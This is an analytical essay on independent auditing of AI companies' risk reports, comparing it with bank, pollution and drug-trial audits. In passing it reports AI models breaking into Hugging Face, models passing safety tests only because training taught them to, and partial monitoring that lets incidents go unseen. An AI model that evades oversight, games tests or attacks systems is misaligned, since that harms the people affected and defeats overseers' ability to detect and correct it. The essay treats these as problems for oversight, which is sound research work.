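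The fear is reasonable because an evaluator who has seen how one lab trains its models could save another lab months of work. One precaution under discussion was to bar evaluators placed at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make companies harder to compare. Another person told Reuters that, to judge a model's risk, an evaluator may need the information the lab considers most valuable. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic admitted to approving new evaluators' reports and that OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

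Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported that six METR researchers would get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto, but it can still require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of its model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

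*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published five days after the announcement, did not benefit from these terms. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic still had a veto, though it made no cuts.

Anthropic could cut any nonpublic information from METR's November study of research speed, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its earlier restraint may be weak evidence of how it treats sensitive findings, because METR had seen less then and Anthropic had less to remove.

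Anthropic said it made the cuts to avoid speeding up other AI developers. The trade-secret argument is stronger here than usual, because a detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI to accelerate research could help rivals do the same, which is the danger METR was studying. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial lead and keep outsiders from judging for themselves whether the company has crossed its threshold. METR could at least disclose that important evidence was missing and describe some of it.

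### Who chooses, pays and employs the reviewers

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its regulator or remove the examiners. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of a risk report. According to Mowshowitz, the trust hadn't done so for the August report.

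Evaluators want to work inside companies partly because testing only the finished model misses problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened long before any final test could have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to place its own staff inside companies, but outsiders can check the timing of the break-in independently.

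OpenAI has been less open than it promised. In September Altman offered outside evaluators "employee level" access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a pilot program, weeks after firing the employee who dealt with METR. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than Altman's offer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

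Payment is probably the easiest problem to solve. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consulting company. Even a consultancy that gets little of its income from any one client depends on corporate clients in general, and they may avoid a firm known for harsh verdicts. METR also still needs the companies' permission, whatever the rules about payment.

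Evaluators and companies also recruit from the same small group of people, as the careers of Benton and Karnofsky show. Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and whose members have long worried about AI.

If those ties made METR exaggerate danger, it would be unlikely to keep concluding that the risk is low. Shared assumptions are a more serious problem. METR's reviews test Anthropic's arguments about the dangers Anthropic chose to cover, and a reviewer who only checks the arguments in a report won't notice what is missing from it. Mowshowitz, for example, thought it odd that the August report left cyberattacks out of its main threat models.

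### Cotra's case for publishing evidence first

Giving evaluators better access won't settle disagreements if nobody knows how to measure the danger. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, NPR, September 2026) reported that people had questions about the state of the science as well as the evaluators' independence. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, EconoTimes, 2026).

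Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because an auditor needs a precise claim and an accepted way of checking it. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to audit, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on a test only because training taught it to pass.

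METR's reviews support her point about vagueness. Anthropic said its tests had found no evidence of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6, but in March METR complained that the company never explained what kind or amount of misbehavior would count as evidence. The rating "very low" is also vague, because two people could both accept it when one means a chance of 1 in 10,000 and the other means 1 in 100.

Cotra still thinks auditing is valuable, but says the field most needs more evidence, and that companies and evaluators should publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, which is hard to arrange privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a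 friendly one.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims that companies make. The proposal draws on auditing in other high-stakes industries. Simply being asked for claims that someone could disprove might make companies more precise. METR's reviews also show that checking is useful before the science is settled, since it doesn't take a theory of AI motives to see that Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no.

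Cotra's proposal would give evaluators like her employer more work, but it would also expose them to more criticism, so self-interest is a weaker explanation for it. The harder problem is that some evidence is dangerous or expensive to publish. She admits that METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which she considers fairly open, didn't include the prompts or code her team used.

When the main objection to publishing is that competitors could use the information, publishing later may be a reasonable compromise. AI research moves so fast that details of Anthropic's methods in July 2026 may be of little use to a rival by the end of 2027. Anthropic could promise to publish the evidence it cut from METR's study by then, so that outsiders could check who was right about the threshold.

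## How far to trust a self-reported risk assessment

Banks estimate how risky their own loans are, factories hire the people who measure their pollution, and drug companies pay for trials of their own drugs. Researchers have measured how much these arrangements distort the results. AI companies' risk assessments are much harder to check, so these industries are the best available guide to how distorted those assessments might be and what reduces the distortion.

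### Banks' estimates of their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers don't repay. Banks usually prefer to hold less of it. Basel II, an international agreement which Germany implemented in 2007, let banks use their own estimates of each borrower's chance of default to calculate how much capital they needed. A lower estimate therefore saved the bank money.

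Supervisors had to approve each bank's risk models, so German banks moved to the new system one group of loans at a time. During the transition, two banks could be lending to the same firm when only one bank's estimate of the firm's risk affected how much capital that bank had to hold. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares the two banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year. Both banks were estimating the chance that the firm would default within a year.

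Banks' estimates of default rates were 22 to 29 percent lower when those estimates affected their capital requirements. If the 45 banks that chose the new system had used actual default rates instead of their own estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

The banks seem to have known that these loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on them. But they don't appear to have gone back and lowered their risk estimates, since a borrower's estimate didn't change significantly when an existing loan moved to the new system. The underestimation was worst in loans the banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues say their paper isn't about outright fraud, and they think the new incentives made the models themselves less accurate.

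Supervisors had required banks to use a model internally for at least three years before approval and to check it every year afterward. These precautions didn't prevent the bias, though the bias was smaller for the few borrowers with a public credit rating, perhaps because a supervisor could compare the bank's estimate with the rating.

American banks often share large loans, and each has to report its own estimate of the borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates that fifteen banks gave for the same loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported less risk. Their estimates of the chance of default could be a percentage point lower than those of banks with more capital, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third. Individual banks also reported less risk when their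 own capital was lower, so a permanently optimistic culture at some banks can't fully explain the difference.

Begley and colleagues found a similar problem in banks' trading. They write in the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) that self-reported risk is least informative when accurate measurement matters most. Banks underreported more when the financial system was under stress, which is when capital is hardest to find. An AI company may similarly be most tempted to underreport when a model is close to a threshold and a rival is about to release a better one.

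### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. There were sensible safeguards, since auditors had to be recertified every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

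*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. At the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers made surprise visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, and in the second year more accurate auditors were paid more.

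Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. For particulates, the fine particles in smoke, 59 percent of plants broke the limit but standard audits cited only 7 percent, according to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013). Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

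J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the factories also cut pollution by 28 percent, and that Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015. The experiment tested all the changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Changing only who pays an AI evaluator might help much less.

### Drug trials

Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices with other trials. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. The review had too little evidence on side effects to tell whether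 sponsorship made a difference.

Company-sponsored trials did about as well as others on standard checks of research quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. A trial can pass these checks and still favor the sponsor, for example by comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. Company-sponsored trials were also less likely than others to reach conclusions that matched their results.

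Some of the difference may have an innocent explanation. A company that has tested a drug for years may pay for a large trial only if it expects the drug to work. In that case the favorable results are correct and readers shouldn't discount them. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92 percent of trials with only industry funding favored the sponsor, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding. But companies may share the cost of the trials they are less sure about, so this gap could have the same innocent explanation.

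### What carries over to AI

Nobody can check a claim that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe the way a bank can check a default prediction within a year, or an engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again ten days later. If a company releases ten models that each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, there is still a 60 percent chance that none of them does and the company's record looks perfect.

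The size of the bias in AI companies' assessments is therefore unknown, and the German figure does not justify adding a quarter to every risk. The studies are more useful for identifying when bias tends to be larger, which is when the assessor has more discretion, an unwelcome answer is expensive, and outsiders have nothing to compare the answer with. All three conditions often apply to AI companies.

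Some of the researchers' methods could also work for AI. Several companies, including the developer, could assess the same open-weight model, much as American banks assess the same loan. Each company would have to submit its assessment before seeing the others'. Plosser and Santos warn that banks may report what they expect other banks to report, and AI companies already copy one another's safety frameworks.

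The interest rates German banks charged showed how risky the banks considered their borrowers. The nearest equivalent for an AI company may be what it tells investors. For example, Anthropic's prospectus was a useful check on the claims about automated research in its risk report, even though a prospectus tends to list every possible danger.

The drug trials suggest reading the test results before the company's conclusions about them. They also suggest asking which tests the company didn't run, because a careful study of the wrong question will pass most quality checks.

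### How much an answer should change your mind

An example with invented numbers can illustrate the effect of an assessor's interests. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 AI models are high risk. Before any assessment, a model picked at random has a 20 percent chance of being high risk.

A neutral but fallible assessor says "low" for 90 percent of the 800 low-risk models and 20 percent of the 200 high-risk ones, or 720 and 40 models. Only 40 of the 760 models rated "low" are high risk, so that rating cuts the chance that a model is high risk from 20 percent to about 5 percent.

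Another assessor benefits from giving reassuring ratings. It rates 784 of the 800 low-risk models (98 percent) and 140 of the 200 high-risk models (70 percent) as low risk. A model it rates low risk therefore has about a 15 percent chance of being high risk. It rates only 76 models as high risk, but 60 of them are, so a high rating raises the chance to about 79 percent.

Suppose an assessor reviews 1,000 models, of which 200 are high-risk, and gains from alarm, perhaps because it sells protection against dangerous models. It rates 90 percent of the high-risk models and 30 percent of the low-risk ones as "high", which produces 180 correct warnings and 240 false ones. A warning from this assessor raises the chance that a model is high-risk from 20 percent to only about 43 percent.

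| Assessor | Chance of high risk if it says "low" | Chance of high risk if it says "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 67% |
| Gains from reassurance | 15% | 79% |
| Gains from alarm | 3% | 43% |

The practical rule is to give more weight to an answer that goes against the assessor's interests. A warning from a company that would rather reassure people is stronger evidence than the same warning from a neutral expert. A reassurance from that company is weaker evidence than one from a neutral expert, but it is still some evidence if the company would sometimes have rated the risk "high".

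It is often hard to tell whether an assessor benefits from overstating or understating risk. AI companies, for example, might profit from either alarm or silence. If a reader thinks each motive is equally likely, "low" leaves a chance of about 11 percent and "high" raises it to about 48 percent. Both answers are then less informative than a neutral assessor's would be. A reader who is unsure about a company's motives shouldn't assume that it understates risk, because they would then believe its warnings too readily.

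A neutral second opinion can make a self-reported "low" rating much more reliable. If an assessor that gains from reassurance rates the risk "low" and a neutral reviewer agrees, the chance that the rating is wrong falls from 15 percent to about 4 percent, assuming the two make their mistakes independently. A reviewer who works mainly from evidence the company has chosen will tend to make the same mistakes as the company, so the chance will fall less.

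### A reassurance from Google and an admission from OpenAI

Gallagher reports that, in the dispute over Google's updated Deep Think model, the company eventually said additional tests had confirmed the model was "safe to launch". People were already using the model by then. If Google had concluded otherwise, it would have had to withdraw the model and admit it had released it too soon.

Suppose Google would have given this answer for 99 percent of low-risk models and 90 percent of high-risk ones. A reader who had put the chance of high risk at 20 percent would then lower it to about 19 percent. The model was probably low-risk, but a reader who thinks so is relying almost entirely on what they believed before reading the answer. Publishing the test results would have helped readers much more.

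According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A company has almost no reason to invent an attack by its own models on another business, so the admission is close to proof that the attack happened.

OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in is weaker evidence that the company is generally candid. Hugging Face could have announced the break-in itself, and EU law requires companies to report serious incidents, so OpenAI may have expected silence to do it more harm than disclosure. Anyone applying the rule therefore has to compare the answer a company gave with the alternatives it actually had.

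The admission also doesn't show how many incidents nobody noticed. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring covered only 20 percent of samples in the training or test runs behind two of its published cases. If the other samples were similar, about four incidents went unseen for each one the monitors caught. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but its definition excludes, for example, deception in a test designed to provoke it. Nearly all the incidents in the paper appear to fall outside the law.

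### Five remedies and their costs

Readers can discount a biased assessment, but a less biased one would be better. Each of the main proposals for reducing bias addresses a different source of it.

| Remedy | Bias it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers the company doesn't choose or pay | Leniency to win future work | Someone else has to pay, and there are few qualified reviewers |
| A right to publish | Good news comes out and bad news doesn't | Trade secrets or dangerous details may leak |
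| Thresholds written by others | Limits that a company expects to stay under | Rules may be crude or out of date |
| Protection for staff who dissent | Managers decide what outsiders hear | Complaints can be mistaken, and checking them takes time |
| No automatic penalty for a bad finding | Reluctance to find a danger | A bad finding may change nothing |

### Choosing and paying reviewers

Evaluators have proposed their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatures, says AI companies shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, agree about payment but think the rule isn't enough, because an evaluator may still expect future work or access to depend on a favorable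 report. Gujarat's experience supports this concern, since auditors there had an incentive to build a reputation for leniency.

The forum also has a more detailed standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) complains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard can't stop a company from using future access as leverage, doesn't cover pending job offers, and lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In the earlier *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traced the forum members' ties to the industry. For example, the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties show that evaluators could be biased, but not that any of them softened a verdict. A former employee might be a tougher reviewer because they know where to look.

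Strict rules would also exclude many of the people who can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI for specialist nonprofits and government institutes, and many experts own shares in AI companies. Auditors in other industries often avoid getting more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees from one client, which would be very hard for an evaluator that specializes in the handful of frontier companies.

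A central fund would be the closest equivalent to the Gujarat reform. Governments could collect a small levy from AI companies, then assign and pay the evaluators. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require each developer to hire at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of its risk reports, but the developer would still choose the evaluator.

Governments could do the reviews themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, this could be faster than building a private review industry. The proposal it examined would require government testing before release, but the government couldn't block a model, and a company could release its model if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. A government that wanted to help AI companies could then weaken the tests just by underfunding them.

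Insurers are another possibility, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But Trout (2025) acknowledges in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers have sometimes underpriced coverage to win customers, and that some have encouraged customers to hide information. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favors a single specialized insurer for catastrophic AI risks, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Although owning their reviewer would give the AI companies a conflict of interest, each would have a reason to want its rivals inspected properly, because it would have to help pay for their accidents.

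### Publishing what reviewers find

An evaluator that can publish without permission prevents a company from releasing only the reviews it likes. Brundage and colleagues would still let companies correct factual errors and would send disputes about redactions to arbitration. The full report would go to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, while the public would get a summary. This protects secrets, but the public has to trust that the summary is fair.

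Companies may respond by sharing less with evaluators. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that companies may be reluctant to disclose stress tests that reveal weak safeguards. In theory, readers could assume the worst about any missing result, and every company with decent results would then publish them. Plosser and Santos explain that this doesn't work for banks, because disclosing a risk is expensive. It may not work for AI companies either, since a company with good results could have a legitimate reason for secrecy. Readers can learn more from a missing result if the evaluator can at least say that it asked for the result and didn't get it.

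### Letting others write the thresholds

Independent reviewers can't help much if the company has written rules that are easy to meet. Gallagher compares this with accounting, where a nonprofit board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would choose the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

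Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry body to test models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, who based it on the American body that supervises stockbrokers. A joint body would make it harder for one company to set an unusually lenient threshold, but the companies could still all agree on a lenient one unless outsiders controlled the body.

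Banking also shows that thresholds can encourage risk-taking even when they leave companies little discretion. Before Basel II, banks put their loans into broad categories with a fixed capital requirement for each. These requirements were hard to manipulate, but they encouraged banks to make the riskiest loans in each category, because those loans paid more interest and needed no extra capital. Behn and colleagues still think simpler rules might work better than rules based on banks' own models.

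AI laws that set a threshold for training computation have a similar weakness. Developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers, so a model can become more dangerous without crossing the threshold. Such a crude rule is probably better for deciding which companies need a review than for deciding whether a particular model is safe.

### Protecting staff who disagree

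Employees may know that a test was badly designed or that a manager has ignored a warning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Microsoft 75 percent for its "speak-up culture" because its framework lets staff report concerns anonymously and promises them protection from retaliation. The promise is useful, but it is weak evidence of what happens to staff who report concerns. If only four people ran a test, their manager can probably guess which of them complained.

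An internal channel also leaves the company in charge of what outsiders learn. It would be better if staff could talk about safety directly with a regulator or an outside evaluator without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Evaluators could also survey staff themselves. If METR had run Anthropic's staff survey anonymously, nobody would have had to wonder whether the company had pressed employees to change their answers.

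This protection would give evaluators more leads to check, though some would turn out to be misunderstandings or grievances.

### Penalties and honest reports

Removing the consequences of a risk report can lead organizations to report more honestly. Holden Karnofsky felt the pressure that an automatic pause created at Anthropic, but the German banks provide better evidence that such pressure matters. The same banks underestimated risk when their estimates affected their capital and showed no such bias when the estimates didn't.

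The threat of a lawsuit can have the same effect as a pause. After an accident, companies may call lawyers before safety engineers, and they sometimes bury what investigators find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence of this in cyber insurance and finds no reason to expect AI to be different. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbors, which protect people from some legal consequences when they report a risk early.

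But a report with no consequences may be useless. Gujarat's regulator didn't trust the old audits, so it barely looked at them, and factories went to court to end the audit requirement, arguing that nobody followed up. Under the new system, the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their pollution most. AI companies have made no clear public response to most of the serious problems outside evaluators have found. A safe harbor could make this worse if it let a company report a danger, do nothing about it and escape liability for the harm.

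Regulators could try to solve this by punishing concealment instead of bad news. Plosser and Santos cite a result by the economists Kaplow and Shavell that people will report their own violations only if the punishment they expect for hiding them is greater than the cost of reporting. If reporting a danger would delay a model at a cost of $150 million, and a company that hid the danger had a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be more than $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Bad publicity and lawsuits would add to the penalty, but the company would still have a strong financial reason to stay quiet.

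Better detection would help as much as bigger fines. If evaluators working inside the company raised the chance of discovery to 75 percent, a fine of just over $200 million would be enough to deter concealment. Concealment is also hard to prove when a test result is ambiguous, because the company may have sincerely read it in its own favor.

Gujarat avoided much of the dilemma because the factory no longer controlled the report. The regulator could punish a plant for its pollution without giving the auditor a reason to hide it. An AI law could divide responsibility in the same way. The company would hand over its evidence, an evaluator it hadn't chosen would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a regulator would decide how to respond. The company could still influence the result through the evidence it produced, so it would also need to let the evaluator run its own tests.

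Another option is to make the first consequence of a worrying result small. The result could automatically bring in an outside reviewer within a few weeks, while development continued under tighter security. That disrupts a company far less than a pause, so its staff would have less reason to play down the result. But they would know that the review might still lead to a pause, and a few weeks could be too long if the model was already dangerous.
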